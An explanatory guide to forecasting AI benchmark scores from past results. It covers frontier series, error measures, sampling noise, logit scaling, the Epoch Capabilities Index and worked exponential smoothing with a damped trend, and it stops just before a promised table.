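# Forecasting AI benchmark scores with simple time-series methods

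## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly, so it lies between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 100%. The best score tends to rise as developers release new models. The forecasting task is to use the best scores to date to predict the best score in a year, and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is.

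One way to forecast a benchmark score uses only past scores. The forecaster treats them as a time series (measurements of one quantity at successive times) and extends it forward with a simple rule. Analysts have long forecast sales and prices this way, but there is much less evidence on AI scores. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) reports one of the few published tests on AI data, and the series in that test were not records of the best score.

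### Two kinds of series

A benchmark's frontier series is the best score that any model has reached on its fixed set of questions up to each date, so it never falls. For example, if the strongest new model of each quarter from March 2025 to June 2026 scored 31, 38, 35, 47, 55 and 60% on an invented benchmark, the frontier series would be 31, 38, 38, 47, 55 and 60%. The 35% does not appear because an earlier model had already scored 38%.

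In a fixed-model series, a researcher tests one unchanged model on questions grouped by date. Thomas and his co-authors did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on two tests. StreamingQA has questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. In SCIDOCA, the citations are hidden in passages from scientific papers dated 2012 to 2025, and the model must identify the cited papers. Both models did better on the later years of StreamingQA but worse on the later years of SCIDOCA. Since neither model had changed, the changes in score came from the questions. The forecasting tests in the same paper used 19 open-source models, six of them "thinking" variants of others in the set, on 12 dated collections of questions.

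The two kinds of series also have different causes. New research, spending and the timing of releases push a frontier series up, while a fixed-model series follows slow shifts in what people write and ask about. A rule that forecasts one of them well may do badly on the other. For example, persistence, the forecast that the next value equals the latest one, can miss in either direction on a fixed-model series but can never be too high on a frontier series.

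### The terms of a forecast

The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster may use. For the invented benchmark, it is 30 June 2026, when the record stood at 60%. The horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the date being forecast, so with quarterly data 30 June 2027 is at horizon 4. A multi-step forecast has a horizon above one, so the forecast for June 2027 is multi-step and a forecast for September 2026 is one-step. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) says that a forecaster must state both the origin and the horizon. He explains that errors tend to grow with the horizon because the errors of the single steps build up.

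A point forecast is a single number, such as 72% for June 2027. A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value, such as next June's record score, with a stated probability. For example, the range might be 62 to 82%, with a probability of 80%. Chatfield distinguishes this from a confidence interval, which is a range for something fixed but unknown, such as a model's true success rate today. Each prediction interval applies to only one date. If a forecaster issues an 80% interval for each of the next four quarters, and the misses are independent, all four will contain the actual values only 41% of the time.

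One outcome is not enough to judge such an interval. A record of 85% next June would fall outside the range, but so should one in five outcomes when the intervals are 80% intervals. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their prediction intervals. If 13 of 20 did, coverage is 65%. Intervals are calibrated when coverage matches the stated probability, which for 80% intervals means about 16 of 20. High coverage is easy to get with wide intervals, since a range from 0 to 100% includes every possible score. Among calibrated intervals, narrower ones are therefore more useful.

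The 20 outcomes are hard to find for AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Their report for the research organisation RAND, which language models largely drafted under human direction, also says that leading benchmarks often stay useful for less than two years, or eight quarterly data points, before the top models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

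Point forecasts need a measure of their own. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a record of 69% against a forecast of 72% gives an error of −3 points. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors without their signs. In the example of the textbook chapter *Error measures*, where the true figure is 8, forecasts of 10 and of 6 both have an absolute error of 2. The root mean squared error (RMSE) comes from squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose four forecasts miss by −2, 1, 3 and −10 points:

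- MAE = (2 + 1 + 3 + 10)/4 = 4 points
- RMSE = √((4 + 1 + 9 + 100)/4) ≈ 5.3 points

Four misses of 4 points each would give 4 on both measures. The RMSE therefore gives more weight to a rare large miss, which can happen on a frontier series when a single model scores far above the trend. Neither measure shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low. A forecaster who is always 4 points too low has the same MAE as one who is sometimes 4 points too low and sometimes 4 points too high. The average of the signed errors distinguishes the two.

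### Trends, breaks and noise

OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. A rising frontier series is non-stationary. The six invented records average 45%, which is a poor guide to next year when the record is already 60%. Both GPT-5.6 series above are also non-stationary, because one trends upward and the other downward.

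The usual remedy is to look at the changes between neighbouring values, here +7, 0, +9, +8 and +5 points. If the changes scatter unpredictably around zero, the series is a random walk and the best forecast is the latest value, which is the reasoning behind persistence. If they scatter around some other average, the forecast should add that average at every step. This method is called drift, and it extends the straight line from the first observation to the last. The average change here is 5.8 points, so drift puts the record of June 2027 at 83%, while persistence puts it at 60%. A damped trend, in which the growth fades a little at each step, usually gives a forecast between the two.

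A structural break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a series. For example, a record that had gained two points a quarter for three years might start to gain six a quarter once developers adopt a new training method. For some time afterwards, the old data make forecasts less accurate, especially under rules that give those data a large weight. Fixed-model series can also break if the supply of source text for the questions changes. Thomas and colleagues found an abrupt shift of this sort in three large collections of web text used as training data. The sharpest yearly change came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive from which all three derive, widened its coverage. The number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two.

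Part of the movement in any series is noise. A benchmark holds a limited number of questions, and another set of equally hard questions would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole pool, is then

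√(p(1 − p)/n)

for a score p on n questions, each marked right or wrong. With p = 0.5 and n = 50 this is √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 points. Miller's 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a score of 50% on 50 questions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36 to 64%.

| Questions | Standard error at a score of 50% | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.4 points | April 2025 problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark |
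| 50 | 7.1 points | the worked example |
| 164 | 3.9 points | HumanEval, a Python coding test |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning |

The formula can be unreliable for both small and large tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against error bars of this type, which rest on the central limit theorem (CLT), when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions of a small test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 questions are too few to show that the model would never make a mistake. The figure of 7 points for 50 questions is therefore a rough guide, and it is least reliable for scores near 0 or 100%. On large tests, the formula can understate the error when questions are grouped. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads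 a passage may get several questions wrong together. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error was about three times as large.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides this noise into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the randomness in a model's answers. Miller works through a case in which question difficulty is evenly spread, and data noise makes up a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) and prediction noise two thirds. In that case, asking each question on the 50-question test four times and averaging would cut the standard error from 7.1 to 5 points. More repetition could not bring it below about 4 points, because repeating the same questions doesn't reduce data noise.

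The split matters differently for the two kinds of series. In a frontier series every model answers the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and adds little to the variation between quarters. Prediction noise remains, and lucky runs are more likely to set records. Suppose five equally able models each take the 50-question test once, under Miller's spread of difficulty. The best of the five will score, on average, nearly 7 points above their common ability. Because the frontier series never falls, that lucky score stays in the series until another model beats it.

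A fixed-model series gets new questions in every period, so both kinds of noise affect it in full. Thomas and colleagues used 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems spread over 24 months, or about 44 a month. For a model that solves half of them, chance alone would make two neighbouring months differ by 8 or 9 points on average. Persistence forecasts one month ahead had an average error of 8.5 points on these data. The comparison is rough, because the number of problems varies by month and many models score well away from 50%, but it suggests that noise accounts for a good part of the month-to-month error. Noise cannot account for all of the error at longer range, because the error more than doubles when the forecast uses a score 12 months old, and the sampling noise in a score does not grow with its age.

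### Why use past scores alone

Chatfield calls a method univariate when its forecasts depend only on past values of the series itself. Such methods are easy to apply to many AI benchmarks, because past scores are public and a spreadsheet is enough to extend them. They leave out training compute, which plainly affects scores, but developers often do not disclose it. Forecasting next year's score from next year's compute would also require forecasting the compute first, which adds another source of error.

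A forecast made only from past scores leaves out other information, such as the knowledge that a company is about to release a model many times larger than its last one. Testing whether such knowledge improves the forecast requires a simple forecast to compare against. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, says that any evaluation should be based on comparison with reasonable alternatives. Elaborate methods fail this comparison more often than one might expect. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, cites a finding by Morlidge that across several businesses half of the forecasts did no better than assuming no change.

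The fixed-model tests gave a similar result at yearly steps. Chronos-2, a large forecasting model trained in advance on many time series, had an MAE of 1.94 points, against 2.00 for persistence and 2.76 for a fitted straight line. Without persistence in the comparison, Chronos-2 would have looked much more impressive, since averaging all past years gave an MAE of 3.08. At monthly steps, however, persistence had an MAE of 1.74 points and did worse than every method that modelled the path of the scores, including simple exponential smoothing (a weighted average in which older values count for less) at 1.37. Chronos-2, at 1.34, would have seemed well ahead of simple methods if persistence had been the only baseline, but it led smoothing by only 0.03 points.

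## Turning benchmark results into a series

Benchmark results come as a list of models, release dates and scores. Before applying a time-series method, the forecaster has to reduce the list to one value per month or quarter, choose a scale, and check that every value measures the same thing.

The main example here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score with no maximum. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates these scores from many benchmarks together and has published a table of them with release dates, using data from 1 September 2026.

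### All models or the frontier

An average over all new models depends on which sizes of model developers happen to release. Within one week of September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, with an ECI of 136.6, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model with an ECI of 87.3. A month with many small models would pull the average down even if nobody's best system had got worse. A forecast of the best score therefore needs the frontier series, a running maximum that the forecaster updates at the end of each period:

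F(t) = max(F(t − 1), best score among models released in period t)

The resulting series stays flat between records and jumps at each new one. The ECI frontier stood at 136.6 from 12 September 2024 until 17 December, when OpenAI's o1 raised it to 142.7. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and none of the roughly 20 models that followed by mid-August beat it. A fixed-model series should not be converted to a running maximum, because that would erase any fall in its scores, which is real information.

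Some of the steps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by 0.8 points, but Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The true order of the two models could easily be the reverse, yet the running maximum still rises. Lucky runs can set records, so the frontier is also more likely to rise in quarters when testers try more models.

The forecaster must also decide which models the frontier should cover. Epoch separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from all others. GPT-4.5 set a record among non-reasoning models with a score of 137.6 in February 2025, although o1, a reasoning model, had scored 5 points more two months earlier. A single frontier series for all models would therefore leave out GPT-4.5.

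### From release dates to a regular grid

Standard exponential smoothing needs values at equal intervals, but developers release models at irregular ones. The usual solution is to read off the running maximum on the last day of each month or quarter. Applied to Epoch's table, with quarters, this gives eight values:

| End of quarter | ECI frontier | Record holder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 136.64 | o1-mini | |
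| December 2024 | 142.67 | o1 | +6.03 |
| March 2025 | 144.63 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.96 |
| June 2025 | 147.51 | o3-pro | +2.88 |
| September 2025 | 150.00 | GPT-5 | +2.49 |
| December 2025 | 155.07 | GPT-5.2 Pro | +5.07 |
| March 2026 | 158.55 | GPT-5.4 Pro | +3.48 |
| June 2026 | 162.48 | Claude Fable 5 | +3.93 |

The frontier rose in every quarter, by 3.69 points on average. On a monthly grid, 9 of the 21 changes over the same period are zero, and on a weekly grid about 79 of 91 are. These zeros come from the timing of releases. Developers kept making progress in May 2026, for example, although the frontier did not change that month, after a gain of 3.16 points in April and before one of 0.77 in June. Someone who took the latest monthly change as the current pace would have estimated 38 points a year at the end of April and none at the end of May, while the average over the whole period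 was about 15. Smoothing reduces this problem by averaging over several changes, but a run of zeros still pulls the estimated trend down just before the next jump.

A fine grid also makes the series look longer than it is. The 22 monthly values contain only 13 separate records, and the other nine are repeats. Quarterly grouping leaves few values for fitting a method, but half-yearly grouping would leave only four. Quarters are a reasonable compromise when records are broken every month or two, as they were here.

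The dates on which periods start and end also affect the series. Epoch's table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, the last day of a quarter. If the date had been one day later, the change for that quarter would have been zero and the change for the next would have been 4.84 points. The forecaster can test how much this matters by rebuilding the series with quarters that end in February, May, August and November and seeing whether the forecast moves much. The forecaster should also leave out an unfinished period. Epoch drew its data on 1 September 2026, so the table would give a change of zero for the third quarter with a month still to go.

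Fitting a straight line to the records doesn't require a grid, because the regression can use the exact release dates. Epoch fits its trend to the ECI frontier this way.

### Choosing a scale

Raw scores work well enough while they stay in the middle of their range. Further up, a straight line runs into the limit. The invented benchmark that reached 60% in June 2026 gained 5.8 points a quarter on average, and seven more quarters at that pace would put it at 100.6%. The logit avoids this by replacing a score p with

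logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

where p/(1 − p) is the odds of a right answer.

| Score | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

On the logit scale, the step from 90 to 99% is 2.40, slightly more than the 2.20 between 50 and 90%. The share of wrong answers falls to a fifth between 50 and 90%, and to a tenth between 90 and 99%. A forecast x on this scale converts back to a score with 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which always lies between 0 and 100%. On the invented benchmark, the logit rose from −0.80 to 0.41 in five quarters, or 0.24 a quarter. Continuing at that rate gives 80% in June 2027, compared with 83% from a straight line through the raw scores. After seven quarters it gives 89%, while the raw-score line gives an impossible score above 100%.

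The logit magnifies noise near 0 and 100%. On a 50-question test, one more right answer moves the logit by 0.08 if the model already had 25 right, but by 0.71 if it had 48. At exactly 0 or 100% the logit is infinite, so the forecaster has to move such scores inwards first. The current ECI method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, treats anything above 99.9% as 99.9% and anything below 0.1% as 0.1%. The choice of limit is somewhat arbitrary and can matter a lot, since the logit of 99.9% is 6.9 and that of 99% is 4.6. Tim H (2026) makes this criticism of the ECI in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. For a single benchmark, a common alternative is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one to the count. A perfect score then becomes 50.5/51, or 99.0%, on 50 questions and 99.95% on 1,000, so it gets a higher value on a longer test.

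Many benchmarks do not really run from 0 to 100%. A model that guesses on questions with four options will get about 25% right, and if some official answers are wrong, even a perfect model will lose points. With a guessing floor g and a ceiling c, the adjusted score is

p* = (p − g)/(c − g)

For example, 40% on a four-option test with no known errors becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 20%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes both adjustments. It puts the error rate at 40% for the hardest part of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The ceiling is then 60%, so a raw score of 30% becomes 50%. The adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of the ceiling. A raw score of 57% becomes 95% with a ceiling of 60%, but 88% with a ceiling of 65%. On the logit scale, those adjusted scores are 2.9 and 2.0.

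Some measures have no upper limit, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. For these, a logarithmic scale is usually better because it turns equal ratios into equal steps. If the horizon grows from 1 hour to 2, then 4, then 8, the raw increases are 1, 2 and 4 hours, but the natural logarithm rises by 0.69 each time. A straight line through the logarithms plotted against time therefore means a constant doubling time.

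The forecaster should convert forecasts on any scale back to the original units before measuring their errors, because an MAE of 0.3 on the logit scale cannot be compared with one of 4 percentage points. On a natural log scale, an error of 0.69 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. That is a 30-minute error if the forecast was one hour and the actual value was 30 minutes, but an eight-hour error if the forecast was 16 hours and the actual value was eight.

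### Checking that the scores measure the same thing

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7% under the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, manages what it can remember and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, while the Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the text it can draw on at one time).

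Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to the foundation's page on that model. Astra's gain over that score is 33 points with the Standard harness and 70 with the other. On the logit scale the gap is wider, at 1.4 against 7.7. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it belongs in a series of standard results. The 99.9% could start a separate series for the best result with any harness, but that series would need earlier scores obtained on the same terms. If both figures went into one table, the running maximum would be 99.9%, which would make a change of software look like progress between models.

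Smaller differences in the test settings can have a similar effect. Epoch AI reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, without extended reasoning. It scored 47% with a reasoning limit of 16,000 tokens (word pieces), 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000. A record could therefore rise by 11 points just because testers raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000. For the ECI, Epoch now takes each model's best score across such settings. This rule is consistent, but it gives models tested at more settings more chances of a high score.

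The questions can change as well. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it re-marked existing answers to one problem, retested models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4 on the other, and adjusted their scores. Tier 4 had 50 problems, so each was worth 2 percentage points. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A corrected version followed on 12 June. It fixed 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

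This could make a series jump even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model had solved 15 of the 50 old problems, all of them among the 31 sound ones, for a score of 30%. If it solves the 12 corrected problems at the same rate as the sound ones, it will get about 21 of 43 right on the new set, or 48%, an increase of 18 points.

When a benchmark is revised, the best solution is to retest the earlier record holders on the new version and drop the old scores. If that is impossible, the forecaster can use models tested on both versions to find the average difference between old and new scores on the logit scale, then shift the old scores by that amount. With only two or three such models, this adjustment will be rough, and it may be safer to start the series again at the revision, even though this leaves very little history.

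### How the ECI joins benchmarks

Any one benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. The ECI extends the range by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Its equation comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the inverse of the logit. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch compares ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle benchmark from the same series as ARC-AGI-3, with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. For a model with an ECI of 150, the equation gives σ(0.21 ×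 4.6) = 72% on ARC-AGI and σ(0.08 × 4.6) = 59% on WeirdML. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

Models scored on more than one test connect the tests on a common scale. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 90%, so B is 2.2 logits ahead. On a hard test, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%, so C is 2.2 logits ahead of B. If both tests have a slope of 1, C is 4.4 units more capable than A, although A and C were never scored on the same test. In practice, the slopes are also unknown, and the scores never fit perfectly.

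Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This leaves the scale open, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions, as does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. The published ECI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

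In November 2026, Álvarez and Barry kept the equation but replaced this fit with one that estimates a range of plausible values for every parameter at once (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so neither assumes that the ECI frontier rises steadily.

The equation assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but assume it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors were specific to a developer's models. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. An accurate ECI forecast can therefore still lead to a wrong prediction for a particular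 benchmark, especially if a different company takes the record. The equation also assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve. If they don't, a 10-point gain at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as one lower down.

### Past values that change later

Epoch AI explains that because it fits all models and benchmarks together, a new result can shift the estimate for an old model even when no data on that model have changed. The index has also grown, from 39 benchmarks in an early edition to 41 in June 2026 (according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) and 59 by late September.

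In the early edition, whose table ends with models from September 2025, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 144.3 at its higher effort setting, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 146.2. In the September 2026 table, o3 has 147.1 and the same Gemini model has 145.8, so their order is reversed. Part of the shift comes from a rule change, because the early edition scored each effort setting separately. Whatever the cause, the rate of progress a forecaster measures depends on the edition. The gain from o3 to GPT-5, which took four months, is 5.7 points in the early edition and 2.9 in the later one.

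An honest backtest uses the edition that was available at the forecast origin. A backtest from December 2025 that uses the September 2026 table benefits from nine months of later results. No edition exists for origins before late 2025, and the present scale depends on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The code is public, so the forecaster can refit the index without the later models. This removes most of the hindsight, but the remaining scores may include later corrections, such as those to FrontierMath.

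A series also should not combine scores from different editions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November, a week after the change of method. Adding that figure to the table above would show a gain of 11.5 points since June. An unknown part of that gain could come from the new method and the new benchmarks, and separating that part from progress requires a complete table from the new edition.

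### What to record about each observation

A spreadsheet with only a date and a score cannot support these checks. For each observation, the forecaster should write down:

- the exact model version and its release date
- the date on which the score became public, which may be weeks after the release
- the benchmark, its version and the number of questions
- the raw score and, if available, the number of right answers and the standard error
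- the harness, the effort setting, the tools allowed and the number of attempts
- who ran the test: the developer, the benchmark's owner or a third party
- any guessing floor, ceiling or limit on extreme scores used in converting the raw score
- for an index such as the ECI, the date of the edition and the method behind it
- the date on which the forecaster copied the figure

If a score changes later, the correction should go in a new row with its own date, so the old figure remains available for backtests.

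## Making the forecast with exponential smoothing and a damped trend

Exponential smoothing is a family of rules for extending a series beyond its last observation. The forecaster keeps a running estimate of the level (where the series stands now) and sometimes of the trend (how much it gains per step), updates these estimates with each new observation, and uses them to project the series forward.

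The Epoch Capabilities Index can serve as a worked example. Suppose the forecast origin is 30 September 2025. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the records at the end of each quarter from March 2024 to the origin are:

126.51, 130.00, 136.64, 142.67, 144.63, 147.51, 150.00

The task is to forecast the record at the end of each of the next four quarters.

### Persistence, drift and simple exponential smoothing

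Persistence forecasts 150 for all four quarters. Drift adds the average change so far, (150.00 − 126.51)/6 = 3.915 points, each quarter, which gives 153.9 for December 2025 and 165.7 for September 2026. Neither forecast depends on the five records between the first and the last.

Simple exponential smoothing uses every value but gives less weight to older ones. If y(t) is the observation at time t and L(t) is the level, then

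L(t) = αy(t) + (1 − α)L(t − 1)

and the forecast for every future date is L(t). The smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, the latest value has a weight of 0.8, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.032. With α = 0.2, the same three weights are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, so the average reaches much further back. An α of 1 gives persistence. *Forecasting II*, a university lecture, treats the choice as a trade-off: *Forecasting II* (2026) explains that a high α follows the data closely, noise included, while a low α gives a smooth level that is slow to change.

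The same equation has another form that is easier to use by hand:

L(t) = L(t − 1) + α × error

If the forecast was 10 points too low and α is 0.8, the level rises by 8 points.

Averaging helps when a series is noisy and has little trend. This is probably why simple smoothing beat persistence on the monthly fixed-model scores that Thomas and colleagues tested, where each month had few questions. A frontier series trends upward, so the smoothed level lags behind it. If the series rises by d points every step, the level settles d(1 − α)/α points below the latest value, and the next observation is d/α points above the forecast. With d = 3.9, the error every quarter is 4.9 points for α = 0.8 and almost 20 for α = 0.2, compared with 3.9 for persistence.

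With α = 0.8 and a starting level of 126.51, smoothing the ECI records gives a level of 149.4 in September 2025. The existing record is already 150 and a running maximum cannot fall, so smoothing without a trend only makes a frontier forecast worse.

### Adding a trend and damping it

Charles Holt added a trend to exponential smoothing in 1957. His method has two update equations and a forecast equation, given here in the notation of *Trend methods*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, with L for the level and b for the trend:

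- Level: L(t) = αy(t) + (1 − α)[L(t − 1) + b(t − 1)]
- Trend: b(t) = β\*[L(t) − L(t − 1)] + (1 − β\*)b(t − 1)
- Forecast h steps ahead: L(t) + h × b(t)

The level is now a weighted average of the new observation and the previous forecast of it, which already included one step of growth. Including that growth removes the constant lag. The trend is a weighted average of the latest change in level and the previous trend. A second smoothing parameter, β\*, also between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the latest change. If β\* is 0, the trend never changes from its starting value, and if β\* is 1, the trend equals the latest change in level, so one unusual quarter could determine the whole forecast.

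Holt's method extends the trend at a constant slope. On business data, this tends to produce forecasts that are too high at longer horizons, according to Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) in *Wielding Occam's razor*. Gardner, who directed operations analysis in the US Navy, recalls worrying about over-forecasting the demand for repair and maintenance parts, which usually led to excess stocks. In the 1980s, he and McKenzie, a visiting professor, worked out a version of Holt's method in which the trend fades.

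Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, multiply the trend by a damping parameter φ wherever it appears:

- Level: L(t) = αy(t) + (1 − α)[L(t − 1) + φb(t − 1)]
- Trend: b(t) = β\*[L(t) − L(t − 1)] + (1 − β\*)φb(t − 1)
- Forecast h steps ahead: L(t) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × b(t)

With φ = 0.9, the forecast adds 90% of the current trend in the first future step, 81% in the second, 73% in the third and 66% in the fourth. If φ is 1, the trend stays constant and the method is the same as Holt's, while setting φ to 0 removes the trend and leaves simple exponential smoothing. A φ above 1 would make the growth accelerate, which Gardner and McKenzie call probably dangerous in an automatic system.

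Damping also affects the trend estimated from past scores. Each update first shrinks the old trend, so a damped method usually has a lower trend at the forecast origin than Holt's method would. The forecast then reduces that trend further.

The error form is again simpler for hand calculation. The one-step forecast is F = L(t − 1) + φb(t − 1), and the error is e = y(t) − F. The new level is F + αe, and the new trend is φb(t − 1) + αβ\*e. Some software reports the product αβ\* as β, so a forecaster who copies parameters from one program to another should check which definition each program uses.

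### The ECI example

The forecast uses α = 0.8, β\* = 0.3 and φ = 0.9, all chosen by hand. The high α keeps the level close to the latest record, the lower β\* prevents a single quarter from changing the trend too much, and φ is in the middle of the usual range. The starting level is the first record, 126.51, and the starting trend is the first change, 3.49.

For June 2024, the one-step forecast is 126.51 + 0.9 × 3.49 = 129.65. The record was 130.00, so the error is 0.35. The level becomes 129.65 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 129.93, and the trend becomes 3.14 + 0.24 × 0.35 = 3.22. The later quarters follow in the same way:

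| End of quarter | Record | One-step forecast | Error | New level | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 126.51 | | | 126.51 | 3.49 |
| June 2024 | 130.00 | 129.65 | +0.35 | 129.93 | 3.22 |
| September 2024 | 136.64 | 132.83 | +3.81 | 135.88 | 3.82 |
| December 2024 | 142.67 | 139.31 | +3.36 | 142.00 | 4.24 |
| March 2025 | 144.63 | 145.81 | −1.18 | 144.87 | 3.53 |
| June 2025 | 147.51 | 148.05 | −0.54 | 147.62 | 3.05 |
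| September 2025 | 150.00 | 150.36 | −0.36 | 150.07 | 2.66 |

The two large gains in late 2024 raised the trend to 4.24, and three smaller gains in 2025 lowered it to 2.66. The last row gives a December 2025 forecast of 150.07 + 0.9 × 2.66 = 152.5. The forecast then rises by 2.15, 1.94 and 1.74 points over the next three quarters.

The other methods use the same records, and Holt's method also uses the same α, β\* and starting values. The MAE covers only the three quarters up to June 2026, because Epoch produced its table before the end of September.

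| Method | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 155.1 | 158.6 | 162.5 | | |
| Drift | 153.9 | 157.8 | 161.7 | 165.7 | 0.9 |
| Holt's method | 153.7 | 157.1 | 160.6 | 164.0 | 1.6 |
| Damped trend | 152.5 | 154.6 | 156.6 | 158.3 | 4.2 |
| Persistence | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 8.7 |
| Simple smoothing | 149.4 | 149.4 | 149.4 | 149.4 | 9.3 |

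Every forecast was too low. The damped-trend forecast for June 2026 was 5.9 points short, and damping the trend after the forecast origin accounted for only 1.5 of those points. The other 4.4 would have remained even if the trend had stayed at 2.66 points a quarter, because the record gained 4.16 points a quarter over the following nine months, faster than in 2025.

The best method for the ECI depends on the forecast origin. Moving the origin back to December 2024, with the same parameters and four records instead of seven, reverses the order. The damped trend then has an MAE of 1.8 points over the next three quarters, compared with 4.5 for Holt's method, 4.7 for persistence and 6.1 for drift. Progress had been unusually fast just before December 2024, and drift extrapolated it at the full rate. Just before September 2025 progress had been slow, so the methods that gave most weight to recent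 quarters had larger errors.

The drift forecast also depends heavily on where the series starts. From the September 2025 origin, its MAE would have been 0.7 if the series had begun in June 2024, and 3.8 if it had begun in December 2024, after the two big jumps. The method provides no rule for choosing the starting date.

The example also benefits from hindsight because it uses an edition of the index from a year after the forecast origin. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, scores 153.06 in this table but 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses an earlier edition. That difference of 0.9 points is as large as the MAE of the drift method. Choosing the parameters by hand also makes it easy to improve the results once the outcomes are known. Changing φ from 0.9 to 1, for example, cuts the MAE from 4.2 to 1.6. A forecaster should write the parameters down before seeing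 the outcomes.

### The limit that damping imposes

The multipliers φ, φ², φ³ and so on shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. However many terms are added, the sum never exceeds φ/(1 − φ). A damped forecast therefore approaches a limit:

limit = L(t) + b(t) × φ/(1 − φ)

With φ = 0.9 the last factor is 9, so the limit in the ECI example is 150.07 + 9 × 2.66 = 174.0. The ECI has no maximum, so this limit comes only from the last level, the last trend and φ, and φ matters most. The next table repeats the whole calculation for other values of φ, with the same α, β\* and starting values. Its last two columns show the first quarter-end at which the forecast reaches 160 or 170.

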